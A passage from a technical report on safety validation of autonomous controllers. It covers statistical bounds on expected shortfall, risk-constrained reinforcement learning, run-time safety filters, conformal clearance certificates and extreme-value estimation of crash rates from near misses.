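The Caltech bound uses the result of only the worst run. M cannot fall as the test goes on, so a longer test can give a worse bound. When Akella, Ahmadi and Ames tried the VaR version on 5,000 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the lowest of 30 bounds on the 1% VaR was 0.78 above the true value of 2.33.

Suppose a controller has a loss of 0.2 on almost every run but crashes once in 10,000 runs, with the maximum loss of 1. At τ = 0.025, its true ES is 0.203. A test of 1,000 runs probably contains no crash, and the bound is then 0.296. A test of 100,000 runs almost certainly contains a crash, which raises the bound to 1. A manufacturer would therefore prefer the shorter test, even though the longer one provides far more evidence.

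Other methods use the whole sample. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, bounded the error of the sample ES, which is the average of the worst share τ of the test runs. If losses lie between a and b, then with confidence 1−δ the true ES exceeds the sample ES by no more than

(b − a) × √(5 ln(3/δ) / (τn))

where n is the number of runs. The error shrinks with the square root of τn, which is the expected number of runs in the tail.

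Thomas and Learned-Miller published another bound in 2019, and Pariente and Indelman rewrote it in a form that is easier to interpret. The engineer calculates a margin ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), assumes that a share ε of all cases have the maximum loss, and fills the rest of the tail with the worst runs in the sample:

ES ≤ (ε/τ)ℓ + (1 − ε/τ) × sample ES at tail fraction τ − ε

This bound has the same form as the one for an inaccurate simulator, because the sample is an approximation of the true distribution. The error is proportional to 1/(τ√n), so it is much larger for small τ. The margin ε comes from a confidence band of equal width around the whole distribution, even though a sample estimates small tail probabilities far more precisely than those near one half. Budde and colleagues accept the same increase in error to get a band that holds for every τ at once.

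The table compares the three methods at 95% confidence. The middle columns show roughly how many runs each method needs, at best, before its bound falls below the maximum loss. The last column shows how many trips controller A would need to pass the limit of 15.

| Method | τ = 0.025 | τ = 0.001 | τ = one in a million | Controller A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss (Caltech) | 120 | 3,000 | 3 million | 228,000 |
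| Brown | 820 | 20,000 | 20 million | 66 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 2,400 | 1.5 million | 1.5 trillion | 8.7 billion |

The Caltech bound works perfectly for controller A, whose largest loss equals its ES, but badly for the controller that crashes once in 10,000 runs. If that controller crashes ten times in 100,000 runs, the Caltech bound is 1, whereas Brown's formula gives 0.29 and Thomas and Learned-Miller's gives 0.33. However, Brown's theorem requires losses to vary continuously, so strictly it covers neither controller.

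A slightly modified version of the Caltech method does better than any of them here. Vincent and colleagues note that the method's VaR result is a special case of a bound known since 1945, which can use a lower-ranked loss instead of the largest. If the engineer decides before the test to use the 21st-largest loss, the binomial distribution gives 95% confidence that a new run exceeds that loss with probability at most 29 in 100,000. Putting this loss and probability into the ES formula gives 0.209, close to the true 0.203. At τ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the older VaR bound needs 29 runs, compared with about 890 for the one Cleaveland and colleagues used.

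*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) improves on Brown in another way, by replacing the range of the loss under the square root with the ES. For a controller whose ES is 1% of the maximum loss, this cuts the main error term to a tenth. The reduction is greatest for the safest systems, which are the ones a regulator wants to approve.

### Why the loss needs a maximum

Every bound so far requires a maximum loss. Thomas and Learned-Miller also required one in their original paper, but they wrote that its value did not affect their upper bound. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* after Vincent noticed the error. A higher maximum loss makes their bound looser, while the minimum loss has no effect on it.

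Any method for bounding ES from a limited number of runs needs either an upper limit on the loss or some assumption about the tail. If any controller is given one more way to fail, with a probability of one in 100,000 per run, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the new failure 99% of the time and produce the same results as before. A failure that causes a loss of a billion would still add about 400,000 to the ES at τ = 0.025. A large enough loss would therefore push the ES above any finite bound the engineer calculated from those results.

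VaR doesn't have this problem because it ignores the size of the rarest losses. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) bounds VaR without any restriction on the tail, but its bound for ES requires one.

Pariente and Indelman give a lower bound on ES that discards the worst share ε of the test runs and averages the next share τ. As long as τ + ε is below 1, this bound requires no limit on the loss from a single run. Testers can therefore show that a controller is dangerous from test data alone, but they need such a limit as well to show that it is safe.

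Physical constraints sometimes set the maximum loss. A distance cannot fall below zero, and a car can hold only so many passengers, although it can also injure people outside it. Otherwise the regulator has to choose a maximum, and a higher one requires many more test runs. In the example with 1,000 runs and a largest loss of 0.2, raising the maximum from 1 to 1,000 raises the bound from 0.296 to about 120. Bringing the bound back to 0.3 would take about 1.2 million clean runs. Choosing a low maximum, as in the three-robot test, avoids the extra runs, but the tail-risk limit then ignores any harm above that maximum.

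*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), which covers machines that must plan without seeing everything relevant around them, still assumes that the cost of each step lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. Its error also still grows in proportion to 1/τ. It bounds each step of the plan separately, so it must divide the permitted error among the steps. A plan with 100 steps therefore needs about two and a half times as many runs as a single step.

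### Assuming something about the tail instead

An engineer who cannot give a maximum loss can instead assume that large losses become rare fast enough. Kolla and colleagues assume that the probability of exceeding a loss falls at least exponentially as the loss grows. Their ES result limits the chance that the sample ES is too high, so it is of little use to a regulator, who worries about underestimates.

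*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) covers errors in both directions. For small errors and losses with a light tail, the number of runs needed grows with 1/(τ × error)², so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The formulas contain constants that depend on the unknown loss distribution, so an engineer can use them to see how fast the error shrinks, but not to calculate a bound for a certificate. They also assume that losses vary continuously, which rules out a loss that is zero on most trips.

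In the heavy-tailed case, the engineer knows only that the average of the loss raised to some power p, between 1 and 2, stays below a given figure. The number of runs needed then grows with 1/(τ × error) raised to the power p/(p−1). Halving the error takes four times as many runs if p is 2, eight times if p is 1.5, and 64 times if p is 1.2. The method also leaves out any loss above a cut-off that rises slowly as the test proceeds. This makes the estimate more stable, but a regulator might struggle to defend a safety test that can exclude the worst accident from the calculation.

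Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumption. If the average squared loss is at most 1, their formula gives an error of 0.15 after a million runs at τ = 0.025 and 95% confidence. If the engineer can justify a limit only on the average of the loss to the power 1.5, reaching the same error takes about 520 million runs. A limit on the average is as hard to verify as a maximum loss, because a rare and enormous failure can violate it without appearing in the test. Engineers often fit a curve to the observed tail and extrapolate, which needs fewer runs but more assumptions.

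The same paper also relaxes the assumptions that runs are independent and that records are accurate. If successive runs influence one another but the influence fades quickly, n runs are worth only about n/ln(n) independent ones, up to a constant factor. A million runs would then count as roughly 72,000. If someone has corrupted a share of the records, part of the error remains however many runs the engineer adds. When the average squared loss is at most 1, this part is roughly the square root of the corrupted share, divided by τ, again up to a constant factor. One bad record in 10,000 would leave an error of about 0.4 at τ = 0.025. Accurate records of the worst runs may therefore matter more than a longer test. The result also assumes that whoever corrupts the records does so without looking at them, so it does not cover a manufacturer that deletes its worst runs.

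A single run can change which of two controllers looks safer. Mulumudi and colleagues constructed a heavy-tailed case in which one option has the lower true ES, but replacing one observation can reverse the ranking. The chance of this falls slowly as the number of runs grows. If p is 1.5, a hundred times as many runs reduce it only about tenfold, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

The Caltech bound is fragile in the same way even when losses have a maximum. In the example with 1,000 runs, a single crash, with a loss of 1, would have raised the bound from 0.296 to 1 but added only about 0.03 to the sample ES. A safe controller can therefore fail because of one unlucky run, which a regulator would have to allow for when choosing the test's length and the rank of the loss it uses.

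## Controllers designed to keep within a tail-risk limit

The methods described so far test a finished controller. Engineers can also build a limit on expected shortfall (ES) into the controller, by training it to keep its ES low or by adding a filter that changes risky commands while the machine runs. Both can make a machine safer, but either would be weak evidence of compliance if a manufacturer offered it, because it would show only that the controller keeps within the limit in its training runs or by its own predictions.

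### Training with an ES constraint

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a controller to reduce an average cost, such as travel time. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, added a limit on ES by combining the cost and the limit in one expression, called a Lagrangian:

L = E[C] + λ × { z + E[max(X − z, 0)]/τ − c }

Here C is the cost of a trip, X is its loss and c is the limit on ES. The part in braces is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minus the limit, so at the z that minimizes it, it is positive only if the controller breaks the limit. The multiplier λ, which is never negative, determines how much a breach counts against the controller.

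In each training cycle, the program runs a batch of trips, moves z towards the value-at-risk (VaR), and changes the controller's settings to reduce L. It then raises λ if the estimated ES is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. Chow and colleagues proved that this process converges to a controller that no small change can improve, but only as the number of cycles approaches infinity, and a real training run stops much earlier.

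Only trips whose loss X exceeds z affect the part of the calculation that reduces ES, each in proportion to X − z. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that the usual method discards 95% of trips at τ = 0.05. Trips whose loss equals the VaR also drop out, because X − z is zero for them. In a maze described in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), up to 90% of training runs reached neither the goal nor the hazard and so had identical poor results. When 90% of runs tie in this way, the whole tail consists of ties for any τ below 0.9, so the controller has nothing to learn from.

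The problem is worse when only failures cause loss. Controller A, which fails once in 1,000 trips, has a VaR of zero at τ = 0.025, so only its failures add to the estimated ES. A batch of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The estimated ES is then zero, and the program lowers λ as it would for a controller that never fails.

Recent methods make better use of the other trips. Mead and colleagues keep every trip but treat all results better than a cap as equal to the cap. This gives the same best controller as minimising ES if the cap equals that controller's VaR, which the program has to estimate during training. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a term based on VaR, which a program can learn step by step from all the data. Neither method can learn from a kind of failure that never occurs in training.

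### What the trained controllers achieved

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a small robot to cross a ten-metre arena with eight obstacles. The loss was the number of time steps the robot spent within half a metre of an obstacle, and the constraint required its ES at τ = 0.1 to stay below 10. In simulation the robot collided in 1.7% of runs, compared with 15% for a similar controller without a constraint and 4% for the best controller with a limit on average loss. Two other methods with an ES constraint had collision rates of 12% and 24%, so the constraint alone does not explain the low collision rate.

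In 500 trials on a physical robot, in a laboratory with the same layout, the collision rate was 8%, nearly five times the simulated rate. He and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint gives only statistical signals, so they had also added a check after training. For each position along a route, the check calculates the range of commands that the network could give if its inputs were slightly wrong, then tests nine of those commands for a collision during the next control interval. It rated 99.1% of positions safe in simulation and 99.2% on the physical robot, so it did not detect the increase in collisions.

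Because a collision ended the run and added only 1 to the loss, a robot that drove straight into obstacles could have had a lower loss than one that passed them slowly. The published rule for adjusting λ also compares the limit with VaR plus the mean loss, rather than with ES. If 5% of runs had a loss of 100 and the rest had none, VaR plus the mean would be 5, within the limit of 10, but ES would be 50.

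Many training methods estimate ES with a second neural network that predicts the distribution of future losses. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that the error in this estimate is at most d/√τ, where d is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. The bound is 6.3 times d at τ = 0.025 and 100 times d at τ = 0.0001, and d is unknown because nobody knows the true distribution. They therefore adjust λ using the losses of recent runs instead of the network's estimate. They tested this in a driving simulator where each collision or departure from the road counted as a loss of 1, with a limit of 0.1 per trip. Even so, every method they tried had an average loss above the limit. Since ES is never below the mean, none of them met the ES limit.

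### Filters that act while the machine runs

A run-time filter leaves the controller unchanged and checks each command before the machine carries it out. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a filter for a car that has to stay at least three metres from pedestrians. The car may use up any distance beyond three metres only gradually. With six metres to spare, for example, it may approach at up to six metres per second. The residual is the permitted speed of approach minus the actual speed, and the loss is the residual with its sign reversed.

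At each step, the filter draws ten possible positions for the car and ten for the pedestrian, which gives 100 combinations. It then finds the command closest to the planned one that keeps the average loss in the worst five combinations within a limit. The limit is zero if possible, but the filter can raise it up to a cap when no command is completely safe.

A second rule limits how often the car may use this allowance. A step is bad if its residual is below 1, and no more than one step in any five may be bad. Chang and colleagues calculate how large the cap can be if four good steps must make up for one bad one:

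cap = μ + μ² + μ³ + μ⁴

Here μ is the share of the spare distance that remains after a step with zero residual. The cap of 3.8 corresponds to a μ of about 0.98. If the car starts a five-step window at a safe distance and both rules hold, it also ends the window at a safe distance.

Because the ES calculation is slow, the car normally uses a simpler filter that ignores uncertainty, and switches to the ES filter when bad steps use up the allowance. The hardest test had three pedestrians whose positions were uncertain by up to five metres in each direction. Over 300 runs, the simple filter alone kept the car more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian 67% of the time. The ES filter, set to allow no risk, did so 98% of the time but made wide detours. The two versions of the switching system managed 94% and 96% with less than half the computing time.

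The switching system therefore failed in about one run in 20, despite the theorem. The theorem assumes that no more than one step in five is bad, but the filter does not enforce this. Even with an admitted risk of zero, the ES filter accepts a residual of zero, which counts as bad. The optimiser also flagged about 16% of steps as having no acceptable command, even in the successful runs.

Some systems use ES to choose between plans without setting a limit. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scores 64 candidate trajectories using a network's predictions of how each would turn out in four imagined futures. The score combines the mean predicted outcome with the average of the worst 20%. This method improved results on three driving benchmarks, but the car always takes the highest-scoring trajectory, even if all 64 are dangerous.

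### A clearance certificate for planned trajectories

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, address the problem of wrong predictions by comparing them with what happened. Their method certifies that a planned trajectory will not touch another road user over the next four seconds. It uses conformal calibration, which works as follows for a target of 90%:

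1. Fix the whole procedure that predicts traffic and chooses a trajectory.
2. Apply it to 150 recorded drives. For each one, subtract the actual clearance from the predicted clearance to find how far the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the 150 differences from smallest to largest and take the 136th as the correction. The number 136 is 90% of 151, rounded up.
4. For each new trajectory, subtract the correction from the predicted clearance, and issue a certificate if the result is zero or more.

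If a new drive comes from the same population as the 150, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 151 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 136/151 chance, just over 90%, of being no larger than the correction. This holds even if the predictions are bad, but bad predictions lead to a large correction and few certificates.

Chang and Ahmed used 300 driving sessions from the nuPlan dataset, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They randomly chose 150 for calibration and tested on the other 150. Each session had one planning decision, for which the planner proposed 15 trajectories. One version predicted the clearance from a single forecast of the traffic. The others sampled many forecasts and used the ES, which is the average of the worst 30% or 10% of the resulting clearances. In the table, coverage is the share of test sessions in which the actual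 clearance was at least the corrected prediction. A false certificate means the trajectory would have overlapped another road user.

| Prediction | Target | Correction (metres) | Coverage | Certified | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 | 93.3% | 68.7% | 1 of 150 |
| ES, worst 30% | 90% | 0.03 | 96.0% | 87.3% | 3 of 150 |
| ES, worst 10% | 90% | 0.03 | 96.7% | 87.3% | 3 of 150 |
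| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 | 96.7% | 40.7% | 1 of 150 |
| ES, worst 30% | 95% | 0.24 | 97.3% | 86.0% | 3 of 150 |
| ES, worst 10% | 95% | 0.24 | 97.3% | 84.0% | 2 of 150 |

With ES, the planner could certify 131 sessions instead of 103 at the 90% target, because the ES predictions were already cautious and needed almost no correction. The guarantee comes from the calibration and would hold without ES. Like a VaR limit, the guarantee does not restrict how far the clearance can fall below the corrected prediction.

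The guarantee limits false certificates to 10% of all sessions, not 10% of certified ones. A planner that certified only one session in ten could therefore be wrong about every session it certified and still satisfy the guarantee. Stricter limits need far more data, and a limit of one in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration sessions, because with fewer the method sets the correction to infinity and certifies nothing.

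The certificate also depends on where the car drives. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the single forecast was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. A company that calibrated on all three cities and then operated only in Singapore would have no guarantee there. With ES, the corrections varied much less, from 0.02 to 0.24 metres, although each came from only 50 sessions.

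The actual clearances came from recorded traffic, which could not react to the planner's chosen trajectory. Chang and Ahmed also tried a related filter in a simulation where the car replanned repeatedly, but they left out the calibrated correction, so the guarantee did not apply. In 50 scenarios, the filter kept the original plan 93% of the time and did not change the overall collision results. To extend the guarantee to continuous driving, they would need to calibrate the complete system, including its replanning, on separate driving sessions.

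### Predictions, steps and trips

A controller can report that it is within its limit because its predictions are wrong. In Chang and Ahmed's calibration sessions, the single forecast overstated the clearance by at least 1.43 metres in 15 of 150 cases, and by at least 3.66 metres in seven. A filter using the same forecasts would not have detected these errors. Even with a correct model, a filter may miss rare movements if it takes too few samples. If it samples ten pedestrian positions per step, a movement with a probability of one in 1,000 is missing from 99% of its calculations. A controller trained against the regulator's test may also learn to pass it without becoming safer.

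A filter that checks only the risk of each step also permits far more risk over a whole trip, which is the risk the regulator cares about. Suppose the filter acts 50 times a second on a 20-second trip, and each of the 1,000 steps has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm of 10. At τ = 0.025, the ES is 0.004 per step but 4 per trip.

### Plans that later break their own limit

An engineer could instead have the controller recalculate the ES of the whole remaining trip as the trip unfolds. The results can contradict one another. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the extreme case, in which one option is riskier than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, yet counts as less risky today.

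Suppose a delivery vehicle finds its lane blocked on 10% of trips. It can steer round the obstacle, which causes harm of 10 one time in five, or brake hard, which always causes harm of 3. If the lane is clear, there is no harm. The regulator limits ES to 2.5 at τ = 0.1.

| Plan if the lane is blocked | ES at the start of the trip | ES once the lane is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Steer round | 2 | 10 |
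| Brake hard | 3 | 3 |

At the start of a trip, the worst 10% of possible trips are those with a blocked lane. Steering causes harm of 10 in a fifth of these, so it has an ES of 2 and is the only plan within the limit. Once the lane is blocked, the worst 10% of the remaining possibilities are all collisions, so the ES of steering rises to 10. Neither plan now meets the limit, but braking has the lower ES, so a vehicle that recalculates at this point will brake. If it brakes every time the lane is blocked, the ES of its trips is 3, which exceeds the limit even though the vehicle began every trip with a plan that met it.

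The vehicle could avoid the contradiction by keeping to its original plan. Chow and colleagues do something similar by giving the controller a running total of the loss so far, so that its decisions still take the whole trip into account. But keeping to the plan means steering round the obstacle despite a one-in-five chance of harm, which a passenger or a court might find hard to accept. In a two-stage finance example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021), a trader who ignored the contradiction and planned with ordinary ES set aside 6% too little capital.

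Another solution is to apply ES one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the trip. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) builds controllers on risk measures of this kind. In the example, with this method, steering scores 10 and braking 3 both before and after the vehicle finds the lane blocked, so the two judgements agree.

However, the step-by-step figure can differ from the ES of the whole trip. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives a two-step example with four equally likely outcomes, the two worst of which have costs of 2 and 4. At τ = 0.5, the ES of the whole run is 3, but taking the worst half at each step leaves only the outcome with a cost of 4.

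The step-by-step figure can also be too low. In the earlier coin-toss example, the step-by-step figure is 10 because each of the bank's two portfolios has an ES of 10, but the ES of the bank's overall loss is 12.5. A controller could therefore satisfy a step-by-step limit of 10 at every moment and still exceed the same limit on whole trips.

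## Estimating severe failures from near misses

A controller with a built-in limit needs as much testing as any other to confirm that it meets the limit. Without assumptions about the tail, confirming a bound on expected shortfall (ES) takes at least about 3/τ runs. Testers can avoid many of those runs by using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, but they must assume how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Engineers first used the theory to design structures for forces larger than any on record. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of a coastal barrier that must last 100 years when the sea-level records cover only ten. Similarly, a carmaker can use near misses to estimate how often its cars will crash.

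### Fitting the tail

The method needs a graded loss and has four steps:

1. Choose a loss that measures how close the machine came to failing, and record its largest value on each trip.
2. Choose a threshold u that only a small share ζ of trips exceed.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, which are the amounts by which those trips exceed u.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often the loss will exceed levels that no trip has reached.

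The generalised Pareto distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. For any level x above u, it gives

P(X > x) = ζ × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ reflects the typical size of an excess, and ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rarer. If ξ is zero, the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier; at ξ = 0.5, the probability falls with the inverse square of the loss. If ξ is negative, losses above u − σ/ξ are impossible.

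Engineers use this distribution for much the same reason that they use the normal distribution for averages. For most continuous distributions they work with, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The theory does not specify how high the threshold must be. A low threshold includes ordinary trips that may follow a different pattern, while a high one leaves few excesses to fit. According to Åsljung, engineers usually take the lowest threshold that still gives a good fit, which they judge by whether ξ stays constant as the threshold changes. Finding this threshold often depends on experience.

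Setting the probability equal to τ and solving for x gives the value-at-risk (VaR):

v = u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/τ)^ξ − 1]

The excesses over v also follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Their mean is this scale divided by 1 − ξ, and adding it to v gives

ES = (v + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

This holds for ξ below 1. At ξ of 1 or more, the mean excess and ES are both infinite unless the loss has a maximum.

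The table shows how sensitive the result is to ξ when u = 1 and σ = 0.5. The second column assumes a known VaR of 3. The last two columns extrapolate the VaR as well, for a test in which 5% of trips exceed u and τ is 0.0001.

| Shape ξ | ES if VaR is 3 | Extrapolated VaR | ES at extrapolated VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 22 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 150 | about 1,500 |

The engineer has to estimate ξ from the excesses, and the standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. With 100 excesses and a fitted ξ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even if the VaR is known to be 3 and σ stays at 0.5, ES could be from about 4 to 13.

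### How close a car came to crashing

A common measure for cars is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither driver reacted. Shorter times are worse, so the loss is the negative of this time, and a crash has a loss of zero. Another measure, the brake threat number, divides the braking needed to avoid a collision by the most the car can deliver, so a value above 1 means that braking can no longer prevent the crash.

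Time to collision and the brake threat number can disagree widely. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared approaches a stationary vehicle. At 5 metres per second and a distance of 10 metres, the time to collision is two seconds and the brake threat number is 0.16. At 30 metres per second and 60 metres, the time to collision is still two seconds, but the brake threat number is 0.94. *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested both types of measure on data from human drivers and found that those based on an unavoidable collision gave more robust estimates.

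To estimate the crash rate, the engineer extends the fitted tail to a brake threat number of 1. Suppose 1,000 separate events in 250,000 kilometres exceed a threshold of 0.4, and the fit gives σ = 0.05 and ξ = 0. The estimate is then one unavoidable collision every 41 million kilometres. But the 95% interval for ξ is about −0.06 to 0.06. If σ stays the same, the distance is 2 million kilometres when ξ is 0.06 and about 400 billion when ξ is −0.06. A fitted ξ of −0.1 would end the tail at 0.9, so the estimated probability of a crash would be zero.

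ES also depends on how severe the crashes are, which a crash rate does not measure. Applying the ES formula to the brake threat number gives the average braking demand on the worst trips, which is a poor measure of harm. For a stationary obstacle and full braking, the impact speed is the initial speed multiplied by √(1 − 1/B), where B is the brake threat number. At B = 1.5, a car initially travelling at 10 metres per second hits the obstacle at 5.8 metres per second, while one initially travelling at 30 hits it at 17.3, with nine times the energy. To limit ES in terms of injuries, a regulator would therefore also need to model the speeds in severe events and how injuries depend on impact speed.

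### Tests on driving data

The main test of the method used a field trial in which people drove 250,000 kilometres. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung estimated the rate of rear-end collisions from near misses alone and found it reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics. By the zero-failure formula, driving that distance without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that collisions happen less than once every 83,000 kilometres. Under the same formula, the earlier example's benchmark of one collision per 2 million kilometres would require 24 times as much driving as the trial.

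Betschinske and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that the estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the standard test. They also found that accuracy depended strongly on the measure and the fit settings, and that there are no published criteria for choosing the best measure.

In Åsljung's thesis, two ways of fitting data from the same 250,000 kilometres of driving led to different conclusions. The fit that used only a few of the most extreme events implied that the drivers were significantly safer than average. Åsljung's explanation was that they were trained test drivers. That is plausible, but a result close to the average would also have looked like a success for the method. General crash statistics cannot settle which fit was right, because they do not include the true crash rate of these particular drivers.

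A manufacturer that can choose the threshold after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the most favourable result. An automatic rule would prevent this. Åsljung tested several such rules and found that all of them gave a good fit, but some gave more weight to the most extreme events and could lead to a different conclusion. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) combines several criteria to choose the threshold. It applies this method to brake threat numbers from Volvo cars in the field and estimates the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals.

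*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2025 study that used near misses recorded by automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A 2026 extension covered whole road corridors and included near misses with roadside structures. A company with a driving record as long as Waymo's could test the method more directly by estimating the crash rate from near misses in its first million miles and comparing that estimate with the actual rate over the next hundred million.

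The method may be more useful after approval than before it. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) proposes a monitor that estimates a fleet's collision rate by extrapolating from its near misses and stops operation if the estimate is too high. In a simulated field test, the monitor exposed people to significantly less risk from an unsafe system than waiting to count collisions did. Errors also matter less after approval, because a false alarm means some lost operating time and a missed warning leaves the regulator no worse off than relying on crash counts alone would.

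### Crashes without near misses

All these estimates assume that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is reasonable for a driver who sometimes brakes late, because a slightly longer delay turns a near miss into a crash. The assumption fails for a car that does not detect a pedestrian until a crash is unavoidable, a type of failure that ISO 21448 covers. The car keeps driving as if the road were empty rather than braking a little late, so a crash may be the first sign of the problem.

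Suppose late braking causes one crash per 100 million kilometres, and failure to detect pedestrians causes one per million, with no near misses beforehand. A trial of 250,000 kilometres has a 78% chance of containing no crash caused by a detection failure. In that case, even a perfect fit to the near misses would give a crash rate about 100 times too low, and its confidence interval would not reflect the error.

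Near misses can be missing from the car's own records. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car that did not detect anyone, the car calculates no time to collision, and its log shows an uneventful trip. Roadside cameras or a second set of sensors could record the event. Engineers could then measure how late the car detected each pedestrian and fit a tail to those delays, which are closer to the cause of a crash than time to collision is. The estimate would still not account for a kind of pedestrian that never appeared in the trial.

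*PRISMA* (2023) makes the more general criticism that an extrapolated crash probability can inherit the assumptions of the near-miss measure, and that only a large amount of data justifies assuming a fixed form for the tail. A near miss can also mean something different when software replaces a person. Hard braking by a human often indicates inattention, but an automated car may brake late by design and do so very reliably, in which case near misses would overstate its risk. Conversely, a manufacturer could tune its car to brake earlier for every vehicle it detects, which would lower the estimated risk without reducing the number of pedestrians the car fails to detect.

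Some researchers have therefore proposed measures for particular faults. Betschinske and colleagues describe proposals to record how close a system came to unintended emergency braking and to fit a distribution to the tail of those measurements. This requires data from inside the system, which a regulator would have to obtain from the manufacturer.

### Violations that come in clusters

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that the excesses are independent, but one disturbance can push a machine past its limit for several steps in a row. In *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, Ye and Tang (2026) allow for this in controllers that plan by predicting the next few steps. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the disturbances and keep the planned path far enough from the limit that an error will rarely carry the machine across it. They also prove that feedback in a linear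 system can reduce the scale of the errors but cannot change their shape parameter ξ, so it cannot turn a heavy tail into a light one.

The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much violations cluster, and the average cluster contains 1/θ violations. If each of N steps has a probability ε of a violation, the expected Nε violations arrive in about θNε clusters. To keep the chance of any violation over all N steps at ε, the controller has to reduce the permitted probability per step to roughly ε/(θN).

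Ye and Tang tested this on a simulated robot passing an obstacle, with a horizon of 12 steps and ε = 0.001. The estimated θ was 0.248, so violations came in groups of about four, and the permitted probability per step fell to 0.00034. The share of runs in which the robot came too close fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Each figure comes from 300 runs, so the difference is about one run and could easily be chance. The average margin rose from 22 to 29 centimetres. Fitting the heavy tail made far more difference, since a controller designed for normally distributed disturbances came too close in 32.3% of runs.

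The correction had a clearer effect in a simulated chemical process with two reactors, where the chance of a violation over the horizon fell from 1.2% to 0.15%, close to the target of 0.1%. Violations hardly clustered there (θ was 0.92), so nearly all the improvement came from spreading the permitted risk over 12 steps instead of allowing all of it at each one. Clustering by itself permits a looser limit. For the robot, the controller would have needed a limit of 0.00008 per step if violations had been independent, about a quarter of the value it used.

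Clustering reduces the amount of independent evidence that near misses provide. If 1,000 readings above the threshold come in groups of four, they represent about 250 events, and the standard error of ξ is roughly twice what the engineer would calculate by treating all 1,000 as independent. Taking only the largest loss on each trip removes clusters within a trip, but not those that a snowstorm or a software fault causes across many trips.

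### Tails with a known end

In some problems, the engineer knows that the loss has a maximum but not what it is. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) uses extreme value theory to estimate this maximum when certifying a region of attraction, the set of starting conditions from which a system returns to rest. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which resembles energy and must decrease everywhere in the region except at the rest point. The loss is the function's rate of change, so the proof succeeds if the largest rate is negative.

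Checking every point exactly is impractical when a system has many variables. Zanotta and colleagues instead run many searches that climb towards high values with some randomness, divide the results into blocks, and fit an extreme value distribution to the largest value in each block. They then calculate an upper confidence bound on the distribution's upper endpoint and certify the region if this bound is below zero.

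On a standard problem with two variables, they certified 83% of the true region at a nominal 99% confidence, compared with 95% for an exact method using the same Lyapunov function. With a simpler function of their own, they certified 37%. They also finished within ten minutes on a system with 500 variables, whereas the best exact method in their comparison handled at most 20. The 500-variable system was linear, though, and engineers can check the stability of a linear system directly from its matrix. The test therefore shows that the computation scales to large systems, but gives little evidence of how well it would certify a large nonlinear one.

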